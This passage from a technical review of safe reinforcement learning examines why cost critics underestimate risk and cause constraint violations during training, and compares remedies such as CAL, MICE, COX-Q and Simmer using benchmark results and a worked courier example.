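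Li and colleagues tracked cost-estimate errors during training for COX-Q, the method they propose, and four other off-policy methods on five navigation tasks. Early in training, the critics underestimated costs, and the policies exceeded the budget both while collecting data and in separate tests. All five methods use some form of cautious cost estimate, but this did not prevent the early error. Later, COX-Q's bias approached zero, while the other methods' estimates became too high or unstable, so the direction of the error can change within one experiment.

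### Violations during training in the benchmarks

Most of this evidence comes from one family of test environments. Safety Gym offers three robots and three tasks, in which the robot drives to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended Safety Gym as *Safety-Gymnasium* after the software connecting it to its physics engine stopped receiving updates in 2021. They added robots, running tasks with speed limits, tasks with several agents, and tasks in which agents receive only camera images. They also released a library of 16 algorithms and tested them in 54 environments.

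The OmniSafe library supplies many of the standard implementations. According to Li and colleagues, its benchmark results show that off-policy methods have difficulty staying within the budget, both during data collection and after training.

On-policy methods also sometimes violate constraints. Wu and colleagues gave five on-policy methods five million steps each, and none satisfied the constraint on every task. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, CPO exceeded the budget on a navigation task with a car, and the PID Lagrangian method exceeded it on a running task. On Li and colleagues' navigation tasks, on-policy methods kept to the budget but earned much less reward than the off-policy methods.

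The driving experiments of Li and colleagues suggest the opposite of the OmniSafe results. Li and colleagues trained each method for 512,000 steps and counted collisions and off-road driving after the first 5,120. ORAC, an earlier method, explores towards high estimated reward and low estimated cost but does not limit the cost of exploring.

| Method | Type | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
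|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a PID multiplier | on-policy | 3,697 | 4,969 | 5,513 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | off-policy | 1,570 | 1,755 | 1,965 |
| CAL | off-policy | 1,544 | 739 | 1,675 |
| ORAC with COX-Q's critics | off-policy | 3,215 | 3,589 | 3,837 |
| COX-Q | off-policy | 1,665 | 1,123 | 1,794 |

The on-policy method had between 2.4 and 2.8 times as many unsafe events as SAC-Lagrangian. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. Some collisions also have little to do with learning, because other cars in the overtaking scenario change lanes instantly and without signalling, which makes crashes hard for any method to avoid.

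The comparison between on-policy and off-policy agents also depends on whether one counts cost per episode or in total. An on-policy agent that stays exactly at a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode for five million steps incurs a total cost of 125,000. An off-policy agent that learns the same task in 500,000 steps at twice the budget incurs only 25,000. If each unit of cost is real damage, the off-policy agent does less damage in total, even though it violates the constraint throughout.

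The sizes of biases and violations are hard to compare across papers, partly because tasks with the same name can differ. In their running tasks, Wu and colleagues use the robot's speed itself as the cost, so every step provides information. Li and colleagues give a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit and 0 otherwise. They also state the cost budget for these tasks as 5 in the main text and 25 in the appendix, so it is unclear how much cost the agents were allowed. Both groups lengthened the simulation's time step in the navigation tasks to speed up learning.

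### Does underestimation cause the violations?

Low estimates and violations would often appear together even if one did not cause the other, because both depend on the true cost. Suppose the budget is 2.5, a broken critic always outputs 2, and the true cost is 5 early in training and 2 later. The bias is −3 while the agent violates the constraint and 0 once it complies. Underestimation and violation coincide exactly, even if the algorithm never uses the critic. To show that low estimates cause violations, an experiment has to change the estimate and keep the rest of the algorithm the same.

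Wu and colleagues came close to this when they removed the upward adjustment from CAL's cost estimate. Violations became much more frequent, and on two navigation tasks the agent never learned to satisfy the constraint. The adjustment clearly helps, but this does not prove that it works by correcting a bias, because raising a cost estimate has the same effect as reducing the budget. If the courier's critic is already correct, raising its estimate for the fast route from 1 to 1.25 makes the courier lower p from 0.25 to 0.2 and end up a fifth under budget. The adjustment would therefore also help a method that exceeds its budget for any other reason, such as an oscillating multiplier.

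The same problem affects the evidence for MICE, Gao and colleagues' remedy, which adds an extra cost near states that were unsafe in earlier episodes. MICE moved the measured bias towards zero and reduced violations, but the extra cost also counts against the budget. Their worst-case bound replaces the budget d with d − I, where I is the expected total extra cost.

An ablation by Gao and colleagues, which replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, helps to separate the two effects. A constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, whereas larger constants should have produced fewer if a general tightening were enough. All the constants reduced reward, and the original version performed best. This suggests that it matters where the estimate rises, as one would expect of methods that take the level of cost from finished episodes. The evidence is modest because the comparison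 between 3 and 5 used six runs per setting.

Gao and colleagues also trained two cost critics and used the higher output, whereas Fujimoto and colleagues had used the lower output to correct overestimated rewards. On two navigation tasks, this reduced the underestimation of cost but did not remove it. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to correlated errors in the two networks. MICE estimated the true cost more closely and satisfied the constraint better. Methods with smaller bias therefore had fewer violations, but the methods also differed in how much caution they added.

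A more direct test would be to train two agents in a simulator, one with a learned critic and the other with values averaged from many fresh episodes, while keeping the algorithm and budget the same. The difference in violations would show how many are due to estimation error. None of the three papers reports this comparison, which would need far more simulated steps than ordinary training.

### Multiplier lag, slow critics and untrained policies

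*Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes violations to a multiplier that reacts too slowly. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* links a similar delay to oscillating policies. Neither explanation requires a biased critic. The courier knew every cost exactly and still began with six fast trips in a row.

Wu and colleagues can partly separate lag from estimation error, because CAL has a component for each. It adjusts the cost estimate to address estimation error, and it addresses lag with a penalty that grows as soon as the estimated cost exceeds the budget, without waiting for λ to rise. Removing only the penalty caused severe oscillations and worsened both reward and constraint satisfaction. Removing only the adjustment caused violations, so both components were needed in these tasks.

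Three of the off-policy methods in Li and colleagues' navigation experiments, including COX-Q, use the same fast penalty. The budget of 10 per 400-step episode corresponds to a discounted threshold of 1. If the true discounted cost is 2 and the estimate is correct, the weight on cost immediately rises to at least 10. If the estimate is instead 0.9, the weight is 0 because the multiplier λ starts at only 0.001. Multiplier lag can therefore explain little of the early violation in these runs, while a low estimate can switch off the penalty. The policy network would still need time to respond to a correct penalty.

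Violations might also occur because the critic gets too few updates. Wu and colleagues trained the competing off-policy methods on two tasks with 1, 10 and 20 updates per environment step. More updates increased reward but did not improve constraint satisfaction. In the previous section's example, a critic that starts at zero needs about 46,000 updates to reach 90% of the true value, which would take only 2,300 steps at 20 updates per step. A slow start is therefore unlikely to explain violations that persist long afterwards. However, more updates cannot supply missing data, and they also let the policy exploit the critic's errors faster.

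Some early violations would occur even with a perfect critic, because the agent has to act before it has learned anything. Li and colleagues report that their navigation policies start in unsafe regions. In running tasks, however, an untrained robot usually cannot move fast enough to break the speed limit. Violations begin when the robot learns to run, and the critic or the multiplier may adjust too slowly. An experimenter could measure how much the untrained policy contributes by running it without updates and comparing its cost with the cost during training.

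The budget applies only to the average cost, so a single episode above the budget does not show that the policy violates the constraint. The measured average can also exceed the budget by chance. *CRAX* averages the cost of the final policy over 128 episodes and counts the policy as safe if the average is below 25. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 30, the standard error is about 2.7, and a policy with a true average cost of 24 would fail the test about 35% of the time. Sampling error matters most for small overruns late in training, when a good policy uses almost all of its budget. It cannot explain large overruns early in training that recur across runs.

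### Exploration that ignores cost

Off-policy agents often explore by deliberately departing from their current policy, which can raise the cost incurred during data collection even if the policy itself is safe. Li and colleagues tested this by keeping COX-Q's critics and changing how the agent explores. One version had no directed exploration, another used ORAC's rule, and the full method used COX-Q's rule, which limits the estimated cost of exploring.

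In the running tasks, both forms of directed exploration increased the cost during training, but COX-Q's limit kept it within the budget. In the navigation tasks, all three versions performed similarly, and the critics underestimated the cost during the same early period in which the agents violated the constraint. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation, rather than exploration, is the major bottleneck in tasks with sparse costs.

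Exploration was probably not the main cause of violations in the navigation task, but the result does not establish that underestimation was the cause. All three versions started with an unsafe policy and learned from sparse costs, and none used a corrected critic.

The two exploration rules also had little opportunity to differ. COX-Q changes the direction of exploration when the step that would raise reward also raises cost, or the step that would lower cost also lowers reward. Such conflicts arose less than 10% of the time during the first 200,000 steps of navigation, and less than 2% of the time in the box-pushing task. COX-Q also shortens its exploratory steps when recent costs are over the budget, as they were from the start. The version without directed exploration is a more informative comparison, and its similar results suggest that exploration itself added little cost.

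The running and navigation experiments differ in more than the sparsity of their costs. In the running tasks, Li and colleagues discarded the lowest cost predictions to counter underestimation and started the penalty weight λ at 1. In the navigation tasks, they kept all the predictions and started λ at 0.001, although they trained the policy on a cautious estimate of the cost. To isolate the effect of sparse costs, an experiment would have to make the costs sparser within the same task and keep these settings fixed.

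The driving results show that exploration can matter even when costs are sparse. A crash has a cost of 10 and ends the episode, while safe driving has a cost of zero. Li and colleagues gave ORAC and COX-Q the same kind of critic to isolate the effect of exploration, and ORAC still had between 1.9 and 3.2 times as many unsafe events as COX-Q. They attribute the difference to conflicts between reward and cost, which are more frequent in traffic than in an arena with scattered obstacles. This seems plausible, but the driving comparison has only one run per method, whereas the navigation tasks have ten.

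### Independent and contrary evidence

Researchers who were proposing a remedy made all three bias measurements, so they had a reason to choose tasks and methods in which underestimation was easy to see. The measurements could still be accurate, and the same procedure can also detect overestimation, since Li and colleagues found that several cautious methods later became over-conservative. But an independent group would be more likely to test tasks where no large bias was expected.

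*CRAX*, a benchmark from June 2026, is more independent because it does not propose a new algorithm. It compares seven safe reinforcement learning methods on eight simulated tasks, with 500 million training steps per run, and finds that none is consistently best. It mainly compares the reward and cost of final policies, so it can show which methods end up safe but not whether a critic's error caused a violation.

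Its experiments do offer a check on the number of runs, since confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and only slowly after that. By this standard, the six runs used by Wu and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues are reasonable, but the single driving runs used by Li and colleagues are too few. The standard may not apply to much shorter training runs, where chance differences in early experience could have a larger effect.

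Some researchers do not treat underestimation as the main danger. *Safety Modulation* (2025) adds a regularisation term to its safety critic's training to prevent it from overestimating future risk. The critic's targets contain no minimum, so they lack Q-learning's downward bias. The added term is consistent with the early overcaution that Srinivasan and colleagues observed in SQRL, but it is weaker evidence of overestimation than a measured bias would be.

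All the bias measurements come from simulation. Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform and measured how often the bidding policy missed advertisers' targets for return on investment, but they did not report the critic's error there. Measuring it would be harder than in a robot simulator, because every new episode would cost real money, and users and competing advertisers could change their behaviour while the researchers collected the data.

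## Adding a margin to the cost estimate or the budget

An engineer who expects the cost critic to underestimate can allow for the error by raising the estimate or lowering the budget. For the courier, the two have the same effect. If the critic's estimate for the fast route is half the true cost, either doubling the estimate or halving the budget brings p back to 0.25.

The size of the margin is hard to choose, because an engineer who knew how far off the critic was could simply correct it. If the true cost is 1, an estimate of 0.2 has to be multiplied by five, and an estimate of 0 stays at 0 whatever the factor. Most of the methods below therefore compute the margin from something the agent can observe, such as the disagreement between several critics or the distance to a state that was unsafe before. How well these methods prevent harm depends largely on whether that signal appears before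 the first harm.

### Disagreement between several critics

CAL, the off-policy method of Wu and colleagues, adds a multiple of its critics' disagreement to their average estimate:

Q̂ᵁ(s, a) = m(s, a) + k·σ(s, a)

where m is the mean of the critics' outputs, σ is their standard deviation and k sets the degree of caution. Critics with plenty of data about an action should end up with similar outputs. With little data, each output still depends on the random starting weights, so σ serves as a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty.

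Suppose five critics estimate the cost of the courier's fast route as 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, when the true cost is 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so adding k = 2 standard deviations to the mean gives an adjusted estimate of 0.78. The budget of 0.25 then appears to allow p = 0.25/0.78 = 0.32, which makes the true expected cost 0.32. Using the mean alone would have allowed a true expected cost of 0.5, so the margin removes most of the overrun. Removing all of it would take a k of about 3.5. Wu and colleagues use k = 0.5 in all but one of their benchmark tasks, which here would give an estimate of 0.57 and allow a true expected cost of 0.44.

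If all five critics output 0, their standard deviation is 0, so the margin is 0 for every k. This can easily happen early in training, when the critics start near zero and their shared records contain no examples of the harm.

CAL's second component, the fast penalty mentioned in the previous section, is an augmented Lagrangian. It replaces λ in the policy update with

λ̃ = max( 0, λ + κ(Ĵᵁ − d) )

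where Ĵᵁ is the average of the adjusted estimate and κ is a fixed coefficient. Suppose the courier's estimates are correct, κ = 10 and λ starts at 0. The fast route earns 4 more than the slow one, and λ̃ reaches 4 at p = 0.65. The courier therefore stops there instead of going all the way to p = 1, and p falls to 0.25 as λ rises to 4. When the estimate is below the budget but λ is still high from an earlier overrun, the same formula reduces the penalty and saves some reward.

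For the courier, κ adds friction to the spring equation, as the proportional coefficient does in the PID controller. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that, if κ is large enough, a combined measure of how fast the policy and λ are changing falls steadily near a locally optimal policy. They argue that the two components then reinforce each other, because a steady policy collects data in one region, which reduces the critics' disagreement there and so shrinks the margin. In tests on a hopping robot and a navigation task, the disagreement did fall towards zero as the adjusted estimate approached the measured cost.

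In their ablations, a larger k generally lowered costs but could limit reward, while a larger κ reduced oscillations but slowed the growth of reward. Adding critics also generally lowered costs, although the benefit was small except on the hardest navigation task they tried.

### Raising the estimate in the training loss

An alternative is to build the caution into the critic's training. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, adapt a technique from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from stored data. The original method, conservative Q-learning, lowers reward estimates for actions that the data do not support. Reversing the sign raises cost estimates instead. In their setting a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, so the critic estimates a probability of failure. It minimises

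α( E_D[Q̂ᶜ(s, a)] − E_π[Q̂ᶜ(s, a)] ) + ½E_D[ (Q̂ᶜ(s, a) − target)² ]

The first average is over actions in the replay buffer D, and the second is over actions that the current policy π would choose in the same states. The squared error is the ordinary training loss. The other terms raise the estimates for the policy's actions and lower them for the recorded ones, and α sets how strongly they do so.

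For a critic that stores a separate value for each action, setting the derivative to zero shows the size of the push:

Q̂ᶜ(s, a) = target + α( π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1 )

where b(a|s) is the share of records in state s that contain action a. Suppose the courier took the fast route in 10% of the records, the current policy takes it 40% of the time, and α = 0.1. The estimate for the fast route rises by 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3, and the estimate for the slow route falls by about 0.03. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate rises by 0.1. The critic is therefore cautious on average but not for every action.

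This margin has an advantage over an ensemble's because it does not require estimates to disagree. Even if every record of the fast route shows a cost of 0, the cost estimate rises when the policy starts to favour that route. But the margin is zero if the policy chooses each action as often as it appears in the buffer, so the loss adds little or nothing at the start of training, when the policy has collected all the data itself.

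The agent also screens its actions by comparing their estimated risk with a threshold that depends on how often the previous policy failed. In practice it samples 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate, whether or not any of them meets the threshold. Taking the lowest of 100 noisy estimates brings back the bias that Thrun and Schwartz described. If all the actions carry the same risk and the errors are spread evenly over ±0.05, the estimate for the chosen action is on average 0.049 too low.

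Bharadhwaj and colleagues limit each policy update with a trust region, as CPO does, and their bound on the failure probability resembles CPO's. The critic's overestimate is subtracted from the bound, so enough overestimation should bring it down to the chosen limit. Ignoring sampling error, their condition is that the critic overestimates the expected cost advantage by more than

2√(2δ)·γ / (1 − γ)

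With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the condition requires an overestimate of 28. But the critic's output is capped at 1, so the overestimate cannot exceed 2. The condition therefore cannot hold at these settings, and the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

Those experiments used five simulated tasks: two with an agent crossing a maze with traps, two with a robot arm pushing a block, and one with a four-legged robot walking without falling. With a failure limit of 3% and four runs per method, the conservative critic had failure rates up to 50% lower than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better reward. CPO and an ensemble-based safety critic also came close to zero failures in the end, but much later than the conservative critic. For every method, the walking robot started from a controller that could already stand.

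Even with the limit set to 0, agents failed quite a few times early in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the critic's approximation error in that period, which their theory does not precisely account for. The average failure rate fell below the limit after about 500 episodes. They also point out that an agent whose only safety information is a failure signal has to fail a few times before it can learn.

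### The tail of the cost distribution

Worst-Case SAC, which Qisong Yang and three co-authors introduced in 2021, changes the constrained quantity. It takes SAC-Lagrangian and replaces the expected cost with the conditional value at risk for the worst fraction q of outcomes. The critic needs an estimate of the spread of costs as well as their mean. For a normally distributed cost with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the tail average is

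μ + σ·φ(z)/q

where φ is the normal density and z is the point that a fraction q of outcomes exceeds. For q = 0.1, the formula gives μ + 1.75σ.

This formula looks like CAL's, but σ now measures how much the cost varies from one episode to the next. This variation comes from chance, so collecting more data doesn't reduce it. The courier's fast route always costs 1, so a correct distribution for it has no spread and the margin is zero. If the critic wrongly puts all the probability on a cost of 0.2, the margin is still zero. On a busy street with unpredictable traffic, the margin stays large even when the critic's distribution is correct.

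An event that costs 100 and occurs in 1% of episodes shows both weaknesses. If the records do not contain it, the estimated mean, spread and margin are all 0, so the agent takes no precautions against it. If the critic has learned the correct mean of 1 and spread of about 10, the normal formula gives a tail average of about 18. The true average over the worst 10% of episodes is 10, so the formula makes the agent far too cautious.

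Wu and colleagues found that Worst-Case SAC performed worse than CAL on their benchmarks. They suggest this may be partly because Worst-Case SAC learns its variance estimate by bootstrapping, which in their experience was less stable than using the variance of an ensemble. A later version of Worst-Case SAC learns the whole distribution of costs, so it doesn't need to assume that the distribution is normal.

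### Quantile critics and directed exploration

A quantile critic represents a distribution as a list of values. If its five outputs are 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7, it estimates a 10% chance that the cost is below the first, a 30% chance that it is below the second, and so on. The mean is 2. COX-Q, the method of Li and colleagues, pools and sorts the outputs of several such critics, then discards some of the lowest when it computes cost targets. Discarding the two zeros in this example would raise the mean to 3.3.

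Using several quantile critics provides both kinds of spread. Differences between one critic's outputs describe chance, while differences between critics at the same quantile indicate a lack of data. Suppose two critics give 3 and 5 for the highest quantile. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 1. Adding one standard deviation to the mean might then give a cautious estimate of 5 for the worst outcomes, and subtracting one an optimistic estimate of 3.

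In sparse-cost tasks, COX-Q uses a cautious cost estimate to train the policy and set λ, and an optimistic one to direct exploration. ORAC, which James McCarthy and colleagues published in 2025, had already combined a cautious policy with optimistic exploration, but did not limit the cost of exploring. COX-Q adds the limit on exploratory steps described earlier and a rule for choosing their direction.

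The rule applies where the estimated cost is over the budget. Suppose a car can change its speed and steering. The estimated reward rises by 2 per unit of speed and 1 per unit of steering, while the estimated cost rises by 1 per unit of speed and does not depend on steering. With λ = 1, the combined direction is (2, 1) − (1, 0) = (1, 1), so the car would both steer and speed up. Speeding up raises the estimated cost, so COX-Q removes that part of the step, leaving (0, 1). The car then explores by steering alone, which still raises the estimated reward. Below the budget, the direction depends only on reward.

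Li and colleagues trained each policy for 512,000 steps in a traffic simulator, then tested it in 2,000 drives per scenario. They counted a drive as a timeout if the vehicle had not reached its goal after 60 seconds.

| Scenario | Outcome | COX-Q | ORAC with COX-Q's critics | CAL | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO with a PID multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Collision | 99 | 97 | 186 | 194 | 331 |
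| | Off-road or rule violation | 4 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 99 |
| | Timeout | 0 | 887 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Intersection | Collision | 12 | 18 | 23 | 33 | 183 |
| | Off-road or rule violation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 31 |
| | Timeout | 0 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T-junction | Collision | 21 | 28 | 36 | 55 | 195 |
| | Off-road or rule violation | 0 | 5 | 0 | 26 | 94 |
| | Timeout | 5 | 86 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

COX-Q had fewer test collisions than CAL in all three scenarios, but it had more unsafe events while collecting data: 121 more in overtaking, 119 more at the T-junction and 384 more at the intersection. If a crash in training is as bad as a crash later, then by these counts COX-Q's final policy would have to complete about 2,700 drives in overtaking, 16,000 at the T-junction and 77,000 at the intersection to make up the difference. In a simulator only the test results matter, but on a real road CAL would be the safer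 choice at the intersection for a long time.

Like the training counts, these results come from a single training run per method. The gap in overtaking is much larger than chance variation between test drives would produce, but a second training run could still change the order of the methods. Li and colleagues ran CAL with one update per environment step to keep it from becoming too cautious in tasks with sparse costs, whereas Wu and colleagues mostly used 20. Li and colleagues also switched off the part of COX-Q that adjusts the maximum exploratory step to recent costs, because the cost limit was so strict that exploration would have stopped. Without discounting, that limit corresponds to two unsafe endings in 2,000 drives, and no method came close to meeting it in any scenario.

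The training counts leave out the first 5,120 steps, when the critics have the least data. Li and colleagues concede that if the estimates are unreliable at that stage, "the data-collection cost is not effectively controlled." They suggest combining the method with a learned model of the environment or with reachability analysis, which identifies the states from which harm can be avoided.

They also note that COX-Q trains all its critics on the same pool of quantiles, so the critics' errors may become correlated and the critics may agree even on unfamiliar actions. This limitation is relevant to every margin based on disagreement. As one remedy for future work, they propose adding a different fixed random function to each critic's output. The critics would then disagree until they learned from data to cancel out these functions, which might help in the case where all five estimates are 0.

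### Extra cost near remembered danger

MICE, from Gao and colleagues, keeps a memory of unsafe states and charges the agent for coming close to them. After each round, the memory stores the states in which the latest policy incurred a cost, compressed to fewer dimensions by a fixed random projection. The extra cost of a new state depends on its distances l₁, l₂, … to its ten nearest neighbours in the memory:

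cᴵ = √( Σ ξ/(lᵢ² + ξ) ), with ξ = 0.001

cᴵ is 3.16 if all ten neighbours are identical to the new state, 0.95 if each is at a distance of 0.1, and 0.10 if each is at a distance of 1. The method rescales these values, multiplies them by a factor β and adds them to the environment's cost when it trains the critic.

The margin is therefore largest around known hazards, where an underestimate does the most damage. In the previous section's ablation, fixed constants of 3, 5 and 15 all did worse than cᴵ, which supports this design. A constant raises the estimates for safe and dangerous states equally, so it does not steer the policy toward the safe ones.

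But the memory is empty until the agent has incurred a cost, so it cannot prevent the first harm. It also holds only the latest policy's unsafe states. Once the agent learns to avoid a hazard, fewer states near that hazard enter the memory, and the extra cost there falls. A trust region keeps successive policies similar, so the extra cost falls more slowly. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data in fields such as driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive. This would give the agent some protection from the start, if such data exist.

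To avoid overestimating costs for good, MICE adjusts β after each update:

β ← max( 0, γⁿ( β − αe/cᴵ ) )

Here n is the number of updates so far, α is the critic's learning rate and e is the estimate minus the true value. Underestimation raises β before the discount, and overestimation lowers it. Since the true value is unknown, Gao and colleagues use the discounted cost of episodes sampled from the current policy instead. If a harm is rare, the sampled episodes may not include it. Any positive estimate then looks like an overestimate, and β falls when it should stay the same or rise.

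The factor γⁿ makes the extra cost fade in any case. If the critic has no bias and γ = 0.99, the formula reduces β to about 1% of its initial value within 30 updates. Gao and colleagues include this factor to make the critic converge, and they prove that the critic reaches the true optimal cost values. The theorem assumes a finite problem, a lookup table with a separate entry for every state-action pair, and infinitely many visits to each pair. Their experiments use neural networks and continuous states, so the theorem does not cover them. Even where the theorem applies, it provides little information about constraint violations before the critic converges.

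Their bound on violations after a single update does address training, but it has the same weakness as CPO's bound. With the settings that gave CPO an excess of 140, the bound guarantees compliance only if the extra cost totals at least 140 per episode.

The experimental results are better than one would expect from the theory. Gao and colleagues ran MICE for ten million steps on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, with a budget of 25 and six runs per task. In the navigation tasks, it exceeded the budget much less than the alternatives did and achieved a similar or higher return. In the running tasks, it stayed within the budget throughout training. Using more neighbours made the policy safer but took more computation.

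### Tracking the remaining budget

Sauté and Simmer leave the cost estimate alone and work on the budget. Both give the policy an extra input, the budget z that remains in the current episode. It starts at d and changes with each cost:

z′ = (z − c)/γ

The division by γ allows for discounting. Without it, a robot with a budget of 25 has 15 left after ten unsafe steps.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, illustrate the use of z with two paths that cross inside a hazard. Suppose the first path has a cost of 5 before the crossing and 20 after it, and the second has 20 before and 5 after, so each totals 25. A robot that arrives on the second path and leaves on the first incurs a cost of 40. A policy that depends only on the robot's position cannot prevent this, but one that also takes z as an input can.

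Sauté uses z to keep every episode within its budget. For a budget on the average cost, the linear programme described earlier finds an optimal policy that depends on the state alone, so in principle z is unnecessary. Sootla and colleagues nevertheless argue that z is often crucial for average budgets too. On a pendulum swing-up task, PPO-Lagrangian with z almost never exceeded the average budget, while without z it had trouble converging. They used three seeds and the same settings for both versions, and acknowledge that tuning would help the one without z. One likely reason for the difference is that z gives the distance to a violation at every step, whereas the ordinary algorithm detects an overrun only after the episode.

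The variable z records only the cost the agent has already incurred. No network estimates it, so underestimation cannot affect it, but choosing an action still requires predicting that action's cost.

Simmer adds a schedule to the remaining budget, starting training with a strict budget and relaxing it step by step to the real one. Sootla and colleagues raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 in their Safety Gym experiments. Unlike methods that need data before they can compute a margin, Simmer has its largest margin at the start. If an algorithm relies entirely on its critic's cost estimates, a starting budget of 10 keeps the true cost within 25 as long as the critic's estimate is at least 40% of the true cost. In these experiments, however, the multiplier responded to measured costs, so the margin mainly left room for the multiplier to overshoot.

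A fixed schedule does not change if costs are higher than expected. Sootla and colleagues therefore also tried a controller that adjusts the budget based on the gap between the scheduled budget and the measured cost, using proportional and integral terms like those in the PID controller. A second version uses a small table of rewards that they designed to learn when to move between budget levels. Both versions reduced unsafe episodes on the pendulum task when the constraint applied to every episode. The first version did better but needed a sensible schedule in advance.

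In Safety Gym, adding the schedule to the PID Lagrangian method left the return about the same and generally reduced costs, both over training and at the end. A lower starting budget reduced the initial burst of violations but did not eliminate it. Sootla and colleagues consider some initial burst inevitable for this kind of method and see no way to remove it without further assumptions about the environment. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' results with a failure limit of 0 agree with this. A policy that has not yet learned to avoid harm cannot obey a limit, however strict or lenient it is.

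### The price of caution

A margin reduces reward even when the critics are right on average. Suppose five critics' cost estimates for the courier's fast route have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.14. With k = 2, the adjusted estimate is 1.28, so the courier lowers p to 0.195 and earns 6.78 instead of 7. The fast route could add at most 1 to the return within the budget, and the margin removes about a fifth of that gain.

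In some experiments, the margin slowed learning. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found that reward rose more slowly under stricter failure limits, as expected from their theory. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that Simmer needs more samples because it in effect learns a series of safe policies before the one it will use.

Caution can also keep an agent from completing its task. In the overtaking scenario, ORAC had about as many collisions as COX-Q, but it failed to finish 887 of its 2,000 drives in time. Among the drives that did not time out, 8.7% of ORAC's ended in a collision, compared with 5.0% of COX-Q's. ORAC's low collision count was therefore largely due to its timeouts. A car that drives too slowly on a highway may also endanger others, which a cost function based on the car's own collisions does not measure.

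Doing less can be unsafe even by the agent's own cost function. On the advertising platform where Wu and colleagues compared CAL with four other methods, a policy that buys nothing for an advertiser misses that advertiser's target return. In the third week, Worst-Case SAC produced no payments and had a violation rate of 22.6%. CAL had the lowest rate of the five, 18.2%, and more than three times the payments of the next best method. CAL still bid despite its margin, but its violation rate was too high to count as strict compliance.

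A more lasting problem is that the margin can keep the robot from collecting the data that would shrink it. Suppose a shortcut earns 6 more than the usual route and has a true cost of 0.5. The critics have little data about the shortcut, and their cost estimates have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With k = 2 the adjusted estimate is 3, and at λ = 4 the penalty is 12. The shortcut therefore appears to lose 6, when it would actually gain 4. If the robot never takes it, the critics get no new data about it, so their estimates continue to differ and the margin never shrinks. Wu and colleagues' account of a shrinking margin applies only where the policy collects data.

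COX-Q's optimistic exploration addresses this. If it subtracts two standard deviations from the mean instead of adding them, the shortcut's estimated cost falls to zero, giving the robot a reason to try it. But the same calculation would also encourage it to try a dangerous shortcut with the same estimates. The agent cannot distinguish the safe shortcut from the dangerous one using its critics alone, and any method that gathers the missing data carries some risk of harm.

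Each method also adds settings that someone has to choose, and each has a condition under which its margin disappears.

| Method | The margin is zero when | Main added settings |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Safety Critics | the policy acts as the recorded policies did | weight α, size of the trust region |
| Worst-Case SAC | the learned cost distribution has no spread | tail fraction |
| CAL | the critics agree | k, κ, number of critics |
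| MICE | no cost has entered the memory, or β has fallen to zero | initial β, number of neighbours, ξ |
| COX-Q | the quantiles and the critics all agree | number of critics and quantiles, how many to discard, two exploration weights, tail fraction |
| Simmer | the schedule has reached the real budget | starting budget, steps, controller coefficients |

Some settings carry over between tasks better than others. Wu and colleagues changed k only once, from 0.5 to 0.8 for a box-pushing task, but used values of κ from 10 to 1,000. Li and colleagues kept the low quantiles in navigation because discarding too many can suppress learning when rewards and costs are sparse. An engineer would have to find out which settings suit a new task.

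Testing values of k takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a real robot every value tried would cause violations of its own. Comparing five values with six runs each takes thirty training runs, most of them with a margin that turns out to be too small or too large.

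## Guarantees with little data and the prior knowledge they require

No safety margin helps a courier who must choose between two untried routes that look identical, knowing only that one is dangerous. Suppose the dangerous route costs 1, the other costs 0 and the budget is 0.25. If the courier takes the left route with probability p, the expected cost is p if the left route is dangerous and 1 − p if the right one is. At least one of these numbers is 0.5 or more, so every policy exceeds the budget in at least one case. A better critic would not change this, and a more cautious one would raise the cost estimates for both routes equally.

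The first trip reveals which route is dangerous, and every later trip can be safe. An algorithm without outside information can therefore limit the total overrun, but it cannot guarantee a safe first episode. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) call safety without prior knowledge generally "ill-posed", because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the unknown dynamics.

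### A safe policy with room to spare

Suppose the courier also knows a third route that costs 0, and knows that no trip costs more than 1. Taking the left route with probability 0.25 and the third route otherwise keeps the expected cost within the budget, whichever route is dangerous. If the third route costs 0.2, the courier can try the left one with probability 0.0625, so experiments take four times as long, and if the third route costs 0.25, the courier cannot experiment.

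Most of the theory therefore assumes that the agent starts with a strictly safe baseline policy, whose expected cost is below the budget by some gap ξ. This is stronger than the Slater condition, which requires only that such a policy exists. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) also assumes that the agent knows the baseline's expected cost. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agent can estimate the gap by running the baseline for a while. Having a baseline is realistic for a factory with a working controller, but not for a robot that has never stood up.

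### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

To earn more reward than the baseline, the agent has to try other actions without breaking the constraint. Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, solve a simplified version of this problem in which the transition probabilities are given and the agent has to learn the rewards and costs. Their example is a Mars rover that has a model of its own movement but has to learn which ground is hazardous.

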